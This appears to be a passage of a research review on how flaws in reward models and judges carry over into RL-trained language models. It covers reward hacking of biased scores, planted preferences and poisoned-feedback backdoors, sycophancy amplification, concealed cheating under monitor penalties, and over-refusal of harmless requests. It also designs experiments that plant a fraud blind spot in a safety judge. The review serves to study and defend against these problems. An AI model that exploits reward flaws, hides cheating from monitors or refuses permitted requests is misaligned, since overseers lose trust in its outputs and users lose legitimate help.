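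They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering health questions. On each task they rewarded one of four features at a time. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the biased score had clearly diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
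|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Friendly closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words or phrases | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | Fixed format | – | Not exploited |
| Instructions | Certain words or phrases | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Friendly closing phrases | – | Not exploited |

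The odds ratio compares how common a feature is in good and poor answers. Wang and colleagues calculated it from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun, and counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5. In an invented example, self-praise appears in 5 of 100 good answers and 9 of 100 poor ones. Its odds are 5/95 (0.053) in good answers and 9/91 (0.099) in poor ones, so the odds ratio is about 0.53. A value of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups, and a higher value means it is more common in good answers.

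Within each task, the policy learned features with higher odds ratios sooner, likely because GRPO reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer. If friendly closings often appear in good answers, the clean score makes them more common even without the bonus, and the policy then receives the bonus more often. The clean score makes self-praise less common if it appears mostly in poor answers, so the bonus must first outweigh that effect.

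The evidence for this is thin, since it rests on six onsets and a further test by Wang and colleagues partly contradicts it. They repeated two settings with a smaller and a larger bonus and concluded that lower odds ratios still went with later onsets.

| Bonus (α) | Fixed format, instructions: odds ratio | Onset | Certain phrases, health: odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 316 | 0.79 | 133 |
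| 0.5 | 0.86 | 301 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 262 | 0.87 | 70 |

But at bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, policies adopted the phrases much sooner than the format, even though the phrases had the lower odds ratio. The two settings come from different tasks, which may explain the reversal, but they do not support the conclusion.

The odds ratio also does not account for how often the feature occurs. A feature that appears in one answer in 10,000 can have an odds ratio of 1, but the policy would almost never receive the bonus for it. The researchers suggest that rarity explains the two settings without exploitation, which would fit the results on exposure, but they did not test this. It is probably best to use both measures, exposure for how often a flaw earns reward and the odds ratio for whether the rest of the reward helps or hinders it.

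A larger bonus brought the onset forward, but less than proportionally. More than tripling it, from 0.3 to 1.0, moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for the health phrases and only from step 316 to step 262 for the format. Some features are also harder to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. During training, the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of answers at every bonus size, whereas the health phrases rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps with a bonus of 0.5.

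Wang and colleagues also trained a policy on the clean score alone for comparison. On the health benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8 and the policy trained on the clean score reached 47.4. Policies trained with a bonus scored 44.4 when it rewarded certain phrases, 43.2 when it rewarded friendly closings, and 36.1 when it rewarded self-praise. Calculated as transfer fractions, the losses relative to the clean-trained policy were 0.65, 0.91 and 2.5 times the gain from clean training. These losses are in quality, not safety, and each figure comes from a single run.

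A helpfulness term in a safety reward could have the same effect as a high odds ratio. Thorough, well-organised answers score well on ordinary prompts, so training makes them more common on all prompts. If a safety judge tends to miss harm in answers written in that style, training for helpfulness could also move the policy towards the judge's blind spot. None of these experiments tested this possibility.

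### A policy that almost never complies

We can also estimate exposure for harmful requests. In the runs by Lee and colleagues, the policy gave 256 answers per step and 40% of the prompts were harmful, so about 102 answers per step were to harmful prompts. Suppose a planted gap covers one category containing a tenth of the harmful prompts, and the gap scorer accepts every harmful answer in that category. The table shows how many harmful answers the scorer would reward if the policy kept complying at its starting rate.

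| Starting compliance in the region | Rewarded harmful answers per step | Over 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 28.7% | 2.9 | 880 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 154 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 31 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 3 |

The first row uses the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B complied with HarmBench requests before training. At that rate, the model would collect more rewarded answers than the policies of Lyu and colleagues needed, while a model that complies 1% of the time would collect far fewer. Their numbers come from maths problems, so they can't serve as a threshold for harmful requests, but they show that a run could easily end before the policy could learn the gap.

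If the policy never complies in the region, the gap cannot affect its rewards. The two scorers differ only in how they treat harmful answers, so both arms get the same rewards and should end up alike apart from chance. The experiment would then find no transfer, even if blind spots transfer readily once a policy samples harmful answers. A null result may therefore mean only that the starting policy was too safe for the test.

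In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from a set of 30 prompts until the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. Groups with equal rewards, such as eight refusals, may also explain the initial failure, though the researchers did not count such groups.

Experiments on harmful advice also suggest that the starting policy matters. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, rewarded chatbots for pleasing simulated users, half of whom wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drinking. In a therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training learned to encourage these habits. Chat models of the same size, trained with the same reward, rarely did so. The researchers conclude that safety training had made the harmful answers too rare for GRPO to reinforce.

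A policy can still learn a behaviour that it rarely shows at the start. Three of the chat models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed no sign of the behaviour at first, yet the 4-billion-parameter model ended up worse than two smaller models. Sampling 100 answers from each starting model did not reveal which ones would change. That is too few to detect rare behaviour reliably, since something that occurs in 1% of answers will be missing from a sample of 100 about 37% of the time. The constitution-trained models of Khursheed and colleagues also went from rare to frequent compliance, though under a reward that openly favoured it.

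An experimenter can check for this problem before training by sampling the starting policy many times inside the region. If a behaviour never appears in 4,000 samples, its true rate is probably below 0.075%, which in the runs by Lyu and colleagues meant an exposure of at most 0.19. For behaviour too rare to sample directly, EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a method that prompts the model with reasoning that makes an exploit more likely, then corrects the estimated rate for the effect of that prompting. Early in training, this method underestimates the true rate by orders of magnitude, so a low estimate does not rule out a problem.

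Adding more flaws to a judge doesn't ensure that a policy finds one. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models trained on them learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In a harm-category test, counting the harmful answers that the gap scorer rewarded would show whether the policy had encountered the gap. A null result would be evidence against transfer if the scorer had rewarded 880 such answers, but almost no evidence if it had rewarded only three.

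## A planted preference in a learned reward model

Most of the policies described so far were trained against a judge or a fixed rule, so the experimenter knew fairly exactly what the scorer rewarded. With a reward model, a flaw in the feedback reaches the policy only if the reward model learns it from the labels and the policy then learns it from the reward model's scores. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted a preference in the feedback and found it easily in the reward model but only faintly in the policy.

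### A marker, a pattern and slightly biased feedback

Companies often promise not to train on documents that customers upload, but outsiders can't easily check. The experiment was designed for auditing such promises. An auditor could upload documents containing a rare marker, then rate answers higher when they include a distinctive pattern, such as a run of emoji or a string of random capital letters. If the company trains on the documents together with the ratings, its model should become a little more likely to write the pattern when the marker appears.

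Chen and colleagues simulated the company's training on two tasks, answering questions about documents (the RepliQA dataset) and summarising meetings (QMSum). About 1% of the examples carried the marker. Their queries also included an instruction to insert the pattern if the marker was present, so that some answers would contain it. The feedback was a noisy yes or no. In an unmarked example, an answer got a "yes" with probability 0.6 if it looked sound and 0.4 if it did not. In a marked example, this probability rose by 0.1 at the default setting if the answer contained the pattern, and fell if it did not.

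The experiment involved training 100 small policies for each task. Both the reward model and the policy were given the documents in half of the runs, and neither was in the other half. The planted preference works like an inverted blind spot, since a pointless string of letters raises the score, but only on marked documents.

### Two measurements in different units

To measure the preference in the reward model, the researchers took an answer containing the pattern and compared its score with and without the marker in the document. In the policy, they compared the log-probability of the pattern at the same point in the answer, with and without the marker.

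| Task | Change in the reward model's score | Change in the policy's log-probability | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | 0.48 | 0.08 | 17% |
| QMSum | 0.53 | 0.12 | 23% |

Reward models trained without the documents showed almost no change. Chen and colleagues conclude that 17% to 23% of the signal reaches the trained policy, and they describe reinforcement learning as a "lossy transmission channel".

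The 17% for RepliQA is a ratio of two quantities in different units, so it can't be read as a share. The 0.08 is a change in log-probability, which multiplies the probability by e^0.08, or 1.08. A policy that wrote the pattern in 10 of 1,000 answers without the marker would write it in about 10.8 with it. The 0.48 is in the reward model's units, whose scale is arbitrary. Doubling every score would cut the ratio from 17% to 8%, but standard GRPO would produce the same policy because it divides by each group's standard deviation.

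The 0.48 can be compared with the bias in the labels, because a reward model trained on yes/no labels normally outputs the log-odds of a "yes". For a sound answer with the pattern, the marker raises the chance of a "yes" from 0.6 to 0.7, a difference of 0.44 in log-odds. If the 0.48 is also in log-odds, the reward model learned roughly all of the planted bias, and the bias weakened during the policy's training.

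Another problem is that the reward measurement compares one answer across two prompts, while GRPO compares several answers to one prompt. The invented scores below all give a reported change of 0.48, but they would have very different effects on the policy.

| Effect of the marker | Score with the pattern | Score without the pattern | Gap between answers to a marked prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises every answer | 1.00 → 1.48 | 1.00 → 1.48 | 0 |
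| Raises only answers with the pattern | 1.00 → 1.48 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Also lowers answers without it | 1.00 → 1.48 | 1.00 → 0.52 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the reward doesn't encourage the policy to write the pattern. The researchers adjusted the feedback so that marked and ordinary examples earned similar rewards on average, which makes that case unlikely, but they don't report the gap in the last column.

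Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured that kind of gap for a preference that nobody had planted. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then sampled several replies from a separate model and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it scored higher and less common on the others. The sign of the gap within a prompt therefore predicted the direction of the change in behaviour, but not its size.

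### A clear trace in some policies and none in others

Chen and colleagues averaged the change in log-probability over many test examples to give each policy one score. This score separated policies trained with the documents from those trained without them with an AUROC of 0.756 on RepliQA and 0.762 on QMSum. A threshold that flagged at most 10% of the policies trained without the documents flagged 67% of those trained with them on RepliQA and 60% on QMSum, although the intervals are wide (33% to 77% and 43% to 71%).

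On RepliQA, lowering the allowed false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% hardly changed the detection rate. Evidently some policies showed a clear trace of the documents, while the rest looked like policies that had never seen them. Few individual policies may therefore have shifted by close to the average of 0.08. If a third had not shifted at all, the average shift among the others would be 0.12. Someone who trained only one policy could easily conclude that the preference had disappeared.

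As a control, the researchers put random strings in the documents without biasing the feedback towards them. The AUROC was then 0.54, close to chance, so the trace in the main experiment probably came from the rewards and not from memorised text. Planting the preference also made almost no difference to the policies' scores on the two tasks.

### Rare prompts

The paper's appendix on this attenuation reports the ratio of the two measurements and describes it as consistent with a KL penalty, but it doesn't vary any possible cause. Other parts of the paper and other work offer some evidence on three possible causes: the rarity of marked prompts, the KL penalty, and how rarely the policy writes the pattern.

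When Chen and colleagues cut the share of marked examples from 1% to 0.5%, the trace of the preference in the policy weakened, and at 0.1% it was close to zero. They used the same share in the reward model's training data and in the policy's prompts, so the preference could have weakened at either stage. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) found that altering about 0.5% of the labels was enough to corrupt a reward model, but that it took about 5% to change the policy trained on it. Researchers could isolate the policy stage by repeating the canary experiment with one fixed reward model and different shares of marked prompts.

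Theory also gives a reason to expect slow learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy improves slowly when the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the policy is likely to write, however accurately it ranks them. The minimum time for a given improvement grows with V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the rewards for each prompt, averaged over the training prompts. If a planted preference were the only source of variance, confining it to one prompt in 100 would make V 100 times smaller and the minimum time about 4.6 times longer. In practice other prompts also produce variance, so the theorem is less informative about how fast the policy learns the preferred pattern.

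Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the twelve verdicts that Yue and Vance altered concerned only 1.6% of the training questions, yet policies in their study often refused more than their judge rejected.

### The KL penalty

The odds formula from the lie experiments also applies here. When one answer scores Δr more than another answer to the same prompt, Shapira and colleagues give a result equivalent to multiplying the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e^(Δr/β) at the idealised optimum, where β is again the penalty's weight. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress among human raters could bias their labels, and uses the same relationship to argue that training a policy against the reward model can amplify a bias.

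The penalty weights in the canary experiment were small, at 0.04 for GRPO and 0.01 for PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. If the pattern was worth 0.48 on a marked prompt, the formula gives a shift in log-odds of 0.48/0.04 = 12 for GRPO and 48 for PPO. A shift of 12 would multiply the odds of the pattern by about 160,000. To hold the shift to 0.08, the penalty would need a weight of about 6, or 150 times the GRPO weight. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales the rewards before the penalty applies, but the discrepancy is very large.

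The penalty is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. More likely, training stopped long before the policies came near the optimum, since each run went through its prompts only once. The comparison of algorithms doesn't support the penalty explanation either, because the trace was slightly stronger under GRPO, which had the larger penalty weight. However, that difference was not significant, and GRPO also had twice the learning rate.

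### Answers the policy seldom writes

The remaining possibility is that the policies rarely wrote the chosen patterns during training. Chen and colleagues avoided single unusual symbols because models almost never write them, but they don't report how often the patterns they chose appeared in their policies' outputs.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rarity directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding models for producing one film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The models also differ in size, but fine-tuning experiments showed the same pattern. Models first trained to produce the quotation learned the rewarded behaviour quickly, while models trained to avoid it failed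 completely.

Training can also make a rare behaviour rarer. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on text puzzles in which a familiar tool usually works, but the best move after two failures is to try another. When the models' original training data showed that switch in at most one of 232 such decisions, none of 90 GRPO runs learned it. Training cut the small probability the models gave to switching by between a quarter and a half, because the familiar tool kept earning rewards. These runs had no KL penalty, so a rewarded behaviour can weaken without one.

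Most runs also learned to switch in either all nine puzzle types or none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to do so in none, 53 in all nine and 19 in some. The best predictor of learning was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch. The chance of learning was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. Extra successes within a group did little to raise that chance. With the same total number of attempts, nine of ten runs learned to switch when the attempts were split into groups of 4, compared with one of ten for groups of 256.

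To apply this to a planted preference, suppose a policy trains on 5,000 prompts, 50 of them marked, and writes eight answers to each. If 2% of its answers to marked prompts contain the pattern, about 7 of the 50 groups of answers will include it. If 20% do, about 42 will. The threshold of 35 comes from tiny models and may not carry over, but a count this low would make the result depend heavily on chance. That might explain why only some of the canary policies carried a clear trace. The parallel is loose, though, because hardly any of those policies can have learned the pattern fully, since a single policy with a shift of 4 would be enough to give 50 policies an average of 0.08.

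### The same preference data in different policies

A policy can also pick up a reward model's learned preference almost completely. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, first trained a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by quality, and a reward model trained on the rankings also learned to favour the word. In pairs of otherwise similar answers, those with the word scored 5.84 on average and those without it scored 5.23. PPO training then raised the share of the policy's answers containing the word from 19.4% to nearly 100%.

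The researchers then used the same preference data to train reward models for two ordinary models, whose better answers did not tend to contain the word. The word's frequency rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with a rise of about 80 percentage points in the first policy. In that policy, any reward for a good answer tended to reinforce the word too. The comparison isn't exact, because the figures for the two ordinary models come from the point in training where answer quality was highest.

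A string of random capital letters adds nothing to an answer, and an untrained policy has little reason to write one. But some policies already give harmful help fairly often, and a helpfulness score may favour it. The faint trace that Chen and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that a reward model's preference for harmful answers would fade in the same way.

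## Controls that such experiments need

Chen and colleagues found that their planted preference was weaker in the policy than in the reward model, but they could not say why because they did not separate the possible causes. An experiment that removes a harm category or attack style faces the same problem. The gap arm's policy might comply with more fraud requests because its scorer missed fraud, because the scorer became more lenient in general, because the test requests were unusual, or because that one run went badly. The experimenter has to plan for these explanations before training.

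### Comparison arms

In the invented example used earlier, the policy complied with 40% of fraud requests before training, 4% after training with full coverage and 31% after training with the gap. Readers need both of the other figures to interpret the 31%. Without the 40% baseline, they might think training had taught the policy to help with fraud. They might also see the drop from 40% to 31% as a modest success if they didn't know that training with full coverage reduced compliance to 4%.

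A scattered-error arm tests whether it matters where the scorer's errors fall, which these comparisons leave open. Suppose fraud accounts for a tenth of the harmful prompts and the gap scorer passes every answer to them. The scorer in the scattered-error arm instead passes every answer to a random tenth of all harmful prompts. If the policy trained with that scorer also complies with 31% of fraud requests, the damage is due to the number of errors rather than their concentration in fraud.

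The scattered errors should stay attached to the same prompts throughout training, as the errors in a planted gap do. If the experimenter redraws them for every answer, the scorer passes all refusals and 10% of harmful answers on each prompt. J is then 0.9 everywhere, so the policy would still learn to refuse, and the planted gap would look worse than the scattered errors only because the control was so mild.

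Learned reward models need more care, because scattered errors in their labels partly average out. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted preference labels for reward models with 86 million to 2 billion parameters. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal halved, and accuracy on answer pairs, the usual measure, hardly changed. Matching two reward models by their share of bad labels, or by accuracy, could therefore leave them with very different faults. Matching them by the number of wrong verdicts on the untrained policy's answers is safer.

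A gap scorer also accepts more answers overall. If the untrained policy refuses 60% of harmful requests in every category, a perfect scorer passes 60% of its answers and the gap scorer passes 64%. A strictness-matched arm controls for this difference by using the full-coverage scorer with a lower threshold, set so that it also passes 64%. This scorer's errors fall on borderline answers in every category. If the policy trained with it complies with 25% of fraud requests, leniency caused most of the apparent effect of the gap.

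Yue and Vance matched some of their arms after training, by comparing each judge's policies with the three random-rejection runs that had similar overall refusal rates. Matching after training is riskier in a harm test, because the blind spot may itself raise overall compliance, and matching on that would remove part of the effect.

A further arm, in which the reward has a large, known flaw, guards against a false null result. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer without a boxed result, and their policy began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted answers. This showed that their runs were long enough for a policy to find a large flaw. A fraud test could use a scorer that rewards harmful answers about fraud and fails refusals. If compliance stays at 4% even with this scorer, the policy probably wrote too few harmful answers to learn from, and a null result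 for a milder gap would not be evidence that the gap doesn't transfer.

Wong and colleagues used one of the most complete sets of experimental arms so far. They compared monitored policies with the untrained model, a policy trained with the loophole closed, and a policy trained with the loophole open and no monitor. Besides the monitors with random errors described earlier, they included one with perfect labels and one that was only 50% accurate. The 50% monitor's labels carry no information about cheating, so it shows how penalties unrelated to cheating affect a policy.

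### Training prompts and starting policy

The fraud prompts should stay in the pool for every arm. Otherwise, the effect of missing prompts could be mistaken for the effect of missing verdicts. An optional arm measures the effect of not training on fraud prompts by keeping the full-coverage scorer but replacing those prompts with harmful prompts from other categories. If the gap arm complies with more fraud requests than this arm, the scorer's wrong verdicts increased compliance beyond what the lack of training on fraud explains. If the blind spot is silent, the two arms should end up close together, since the policy gets no training signal on fraud in either.

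The starting policy matters just as much. A policy that already refuses nearly all fraud requests will rarely produce the responses that the reward model misjudges, so a null result is weak evidence against transfer. A policy trained only to be helpful has no habit of refusing that could extend to fraud, so its results may overstate the danger for models that companies have already made safer. Testing both kinds of policy guards against underestimating or overestimating the risk.

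A starting policy that almost always or almost never refuses leaves little to learn from, because few groups of its answers contain both refusals and harmful help. A policy that refuses nine times in ten is still workable. By the formula of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 57% of its groups of eight are mixed. If the helpful-only model almost never refuses, brief supervised training on refusals from other categories can raise its refusal rate enough, provided that all arms of the experiment start from the resulting weights.

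The experimenter should report how often the starting policy complies inside the blind spot before training, using enough samples to detect a rare behaviour. An overall compliance rate is not enough to choose that policy. Lee and colleagues report HarmBench compliance rates of 28.7% for Llama and 24.0% for Qwen before training, but either model could still have refused almost every request in one category.

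### Test prompts graded by distance

One set of "fraud" prompts and one set of "other" prompts can't show how far an effect reaches. The table sorts test prompts by their distance from the blind spot and gives invented examples.

| Grade | Fraud removed | Cipher removed | What a change there would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | A training request reworded | A training request with one word changed, in the same cipher | The policy memorised verdicts |
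| New, inside | A kind of scam absent from training | A new request in the same cipher | The gap reached the whole region |
| Neighbour | Identity theft | A different cipher | The policy learned a wider category |
| Distant | Weapons | The same request in plain words | Compliance spread in general |
| Harmless look-alike | How banks spot forged cheques | A recipe in the same cipher | The policy refuses by topic or style |

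The experimenter should assign these grades before training, since grades assigned afterward may be chosen to fit the results. Yue and Vance discovered their policies' losses beyond the capitals of former states only because an earlier test included little-known present-day places.

Test questions that nearly copy training questions can make memorisation look like generalisation. Yue and Vance counted a test question as a near-duplicate if it shared its correct answer with a training question or scored at least 0.5 on a standard measure of word overlap. On PopQA, 324 of the 750 test questions met this rule. Under strict judges, policies' refusal rate on that dataset was 39 percentage points higher for right answers that their own judge would reject than for those that only another judge would reject. The gap persisted without the near-duplicates, but it shrank considerably on PopQA, to 28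 points. Across all three datasets it fell only from 23 to 21. Sets of harmful prompts often follow templates, so they probably need the same check.

Some requests belong to two categories, as phishing belongs to both fraud and cybercrime. Suppose the reward model's blind spot is fraud. If the experimenter counts phishing as outside the blind spot, compliance with phishing requests looks like harmful behavior spreading beyond fraud. If the experimenter counts it as inside, a reward model that still covers cybercrime will catch many of the harmful answers, and the blind spot will look less harmful than it is. Experimenters should report results for these requests separately and limit the main comparison to requests that are clearly inside or outside the blind spot.

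Fraud may also be an unusual category. A second gap arm that leaves out a different category, such as weapons, instead of fraud can test for this. Both gap arms can be compared with the same full arm, so the experiment needs only one more arm. If each gap arm complies more than the full arm only in its own missing category, the difficulty of fraud requests can't explain the result.

### Measuring compliance

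The scorer that supplies the reward can't also measure the outcome, because training favours answers that it passes. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) describes the incentive in a simple economic model. In that model, when a policy can't solve a task honestly, a penalty for detected cheating favours concealed cheating over open cheating whenever concealment is a smaller disadvantage than the penalty it avoids.

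A separate judge can also give misleading results. *PROBE* (2026) describes training an auditor, a model that tries to provoke rule-breaking in AI agents. During GRPO, the number of cases in which a judge found that an agent had changed data without confirmation rose from 133 to 302 across checkpoints. A fixed program that looked for such changes confirmed none of them. Two people labelled a sample covering four rules and found violations in 20% of cases, while the judge found them in 77%.

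A judge with constant error rates can still hide an effect. According to published counts, one judge flagged about 90% of real violations and 73% of cases that weren't violations. If it measured both arms of a blind-spot experiment, a true difference of 25 points would appear as 25 × (0.90 − 0.73), or about 4 points. If the judge tends to misread the style of one arm's answers, the results can also show a difference that doesn't exist.

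Using at least two reference judges, unrelated to the reward judge and to each other, reduces the risk that the references share the reward judge's blind spots. Some risk remains because judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. The two references that Lee and colleagues used agreed only moderately (0.56 to 0.62 after correction for chance), and they disagreed about whether one of the reward judges had missed harm. Naming the main reference before training prevents an experimenter from later picking the one with the more striking result.

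These experiments need human labels for cases the judges can't settle. Lyu and colleagues could check maths answers with a rule hidden from the policy. The rule matched a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 answers. No such rule exists for identifying harmful help, so people should label answers from every arm, taken from the start and end of training, without knowing which arm produced them. It makes sense to oversample answers on which the judges disagree and then reweight the results.

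Low compliance can also come from refusing requests indiscriminately. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen on Jev's probability, HarmBench compliance fell from 24.0% to 5.3% and 4.7% in the two runs, but refusals of harmless requests that merely look harmful rose from 17.9% to 47.8% and 76.9%. A gap arm that behaved this way would refuse fraud too, and an experiment that measured only harmful requests could mistake this for a specific lesson about harm carrying over to fraud. Testing harmless look-alikes as well would reveal the over-refusal.

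A test of ordinary helpfulness detects a broader decline. On everyday instructions, the same two Qwen policies' answers beat the untrained model's only 16.8% and 19.7% of the time. Adding a helpfulness score to the reward raised these win rates to 44.1% and 46.5%.

A policy that can no longer write coherent answers will also give no harmful help, so experiments need to distinguish lost ability from safer behaviour. Wong and colleagues called a run degenerate if its share of correct answers fell below about half the untrained model's. If a policy refuses, blocking its refusal phrases shows whether it can still give the answer. To avoid producing harmful text, experimenters can instead ask harmless questions that need the same knowledge, such as how investigators recognise a forged invoice. Counting every attempt to help as equally harmful can overstate the harm, so graders should also record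 whether the answer would be of any use.

### Why a fixed audit set is not enough

To check that the removal worked, experimenters compare two scorers on a fixed set of answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that no score computed on such a set can show where training will move the policy. They study corrections to a reward model, such as removing its preference for long answers. After a correction, the policy may instead exploit another feature that the reward model wrongly favours, which they call bias substitution. They sort the outcomes by how the true quality of the policy's answers and those other features change.

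| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

The proof keeps the reward model, the correction, the audit set and the KL penalty fixed and varies only the starting policy. Any audit score is then the same for every starting policy, even a score that uses the true quality of each audited answer. Yet the best policy under the corrected reward falls in a different cell of the table for each of four starting policies: success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection.

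The best policy depends on what the starting policy already writes. Suppose a reward model gives overconfident answers one extra point and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.5. Training can then multiply the odds of such answers by about 7.4, according to the odds formula from the lie experiments. A policy that starts with 0.1% overconfident answers ends with about 0.7%, while one that starts with 20% ends with about 65%. The audit score is the same in both cases because the audit set contains the same answers.

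Lamparth and colleagues also produced substitution in practice. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for length, with four runs at each of three penalty sizes, including zero. Compared with no penalty, the largest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens and left accuracy on multiple-choice questions unchanged. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The runs without a penalty stayed at the untrained model's level on both measures, so the penalty caused these changes, not reinforcement learning alone.

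They then re-tested a published correction for length on five reward models. Over a pooled set of answers, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now scored shorter answers higher, and in three of them length correlated more strongly with score than before the correction.

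These experiments need to measure the trained policies themselves. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the possible outcomes of correcting a reward model can be told apart once the evaluation includes answers from policies trained with and without the correction, and measures the answers' true quality and other unwanted features. They recommend tracking at least length, expressed confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reporting any change in the scale of the rewards, and using at least two unrelated starting policies. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models and found that none reported enough to establish success.

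Planting a blind spot for fraud in a reward model can also change how it scores other answers. The edited and unedited models may agree on every audited answer outside fraud and still disagree on answers that the trained policies later write. The experimenter should therefore run both models again on answers from every trained policy, and should track other harm categories and styles of answer, such as a refusal followed by help. These checks catch only changes in features that someone thought to measure. They also depend on a measure of true harm, which still requires human labels.

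### How many runs each arm needs

Two runs of the same experimental arm can end very differently. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports a penalty that kept cheating low with two random seeds and failed with the third. Each run therefore counts as one independent observation of how the scorer affects a policy.

Counting prompts instead of training runs as independent samples makes weak evidence look strong. Suppose each arm has one run tested on 200 fraud requests, and compliance is about 40%. If the prompts are treated as independent, the difference between the arms has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 25-point gap looks conclusive. But if the standard deviation between runs is 20 points, the real standard error is about 28 points. Lee and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling prompts within a run, so the intervals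 describe how that run changed but not how another run would change. Lyu and colleagues resampled whole runs, and Yue and Vance resampled both runs and questions.

A standard deviation of 20 points between runs is realistic. At the key-matched threshold, the share of former-state capitals that Llama refused had a range of 58 points across five runs with the Qwen judge and 43 points across five with the Mistral judge. The range of five draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so these ranges suggest standard deviations of roughly 25 and 18 points. Overall compliance with harmful requests may vary less. The two HarmBench results for Llama trained on Jev's probability, 4.0% and 15.3%, give an estimated standard deviation of 8 points, though two runs are too few for a reliable estimate.

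The number of runs needed per arm is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{d^2}$$

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the effect to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. With s = 20 and d = 25, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 400/625, or 10.0. It slightly underestimates the number needed for small samples, so each arm needs ten or eleven runs.

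Most experiments have used between two and six runs. An exception is *hacktrace* (2026), which used 16 pairs of runs to test penalties for cheating on programming problems. The runs in each pair shared a random seed. The table shows the smallest effect that each number of runs would detect with 80% power, estimated with the formula and ignoring any gain from pairing.

| Runs per arm | Used by | Smallest effect, s = 20 | Smallest effect, s = 10 |
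|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lee and colleagues | 56 points | 28 points |
| 3 | Lyu and colleagues | 46 | 23 |
| 4 | Lamparth and colleagues | 40 | 20 |
| 6 | Yue and Vance, at most, in most comparisons | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | Wong and colleagues | 25 | 13 |
| 16 | *hacktrace* | 20 | 10 |

A few runs are enough to detect a very large effect. Changing the twelve verdicts moved refusal by 85 points, and with three runs per arm, the arms didn't overlap. But with so few runs, some tests can't reach significance at the 5% level. In a permutation test, the p-value is the share of all possible ways to divide the runs that would separate them at least as cleanly. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those are this extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. With four runs per arm, it is 2/70, or about 0.03.

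Showing that a blind spot did not transfer takes more runs than showing that it did. With eleven runs per arm and a standard deviation of 20 points between runs, a measured difference of zero has a 95% interval of about ±18 points, so serious damage is still possible. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points takes about 31 runs per arm, or about eight if the standard deviation is 10 points.

Comparing compliance inside and outside the blind-spot region within each run reduces noise without adding runs, because it cancels anything that shifts the whole policy. Averaging several late checkpoints also helps, because Lee and colleagues found that checkpoints from the same run often differed more than the reward conditions did. Sharing seeds between arms may help less, because runs with the same seed in that study diverged within 50 steps.

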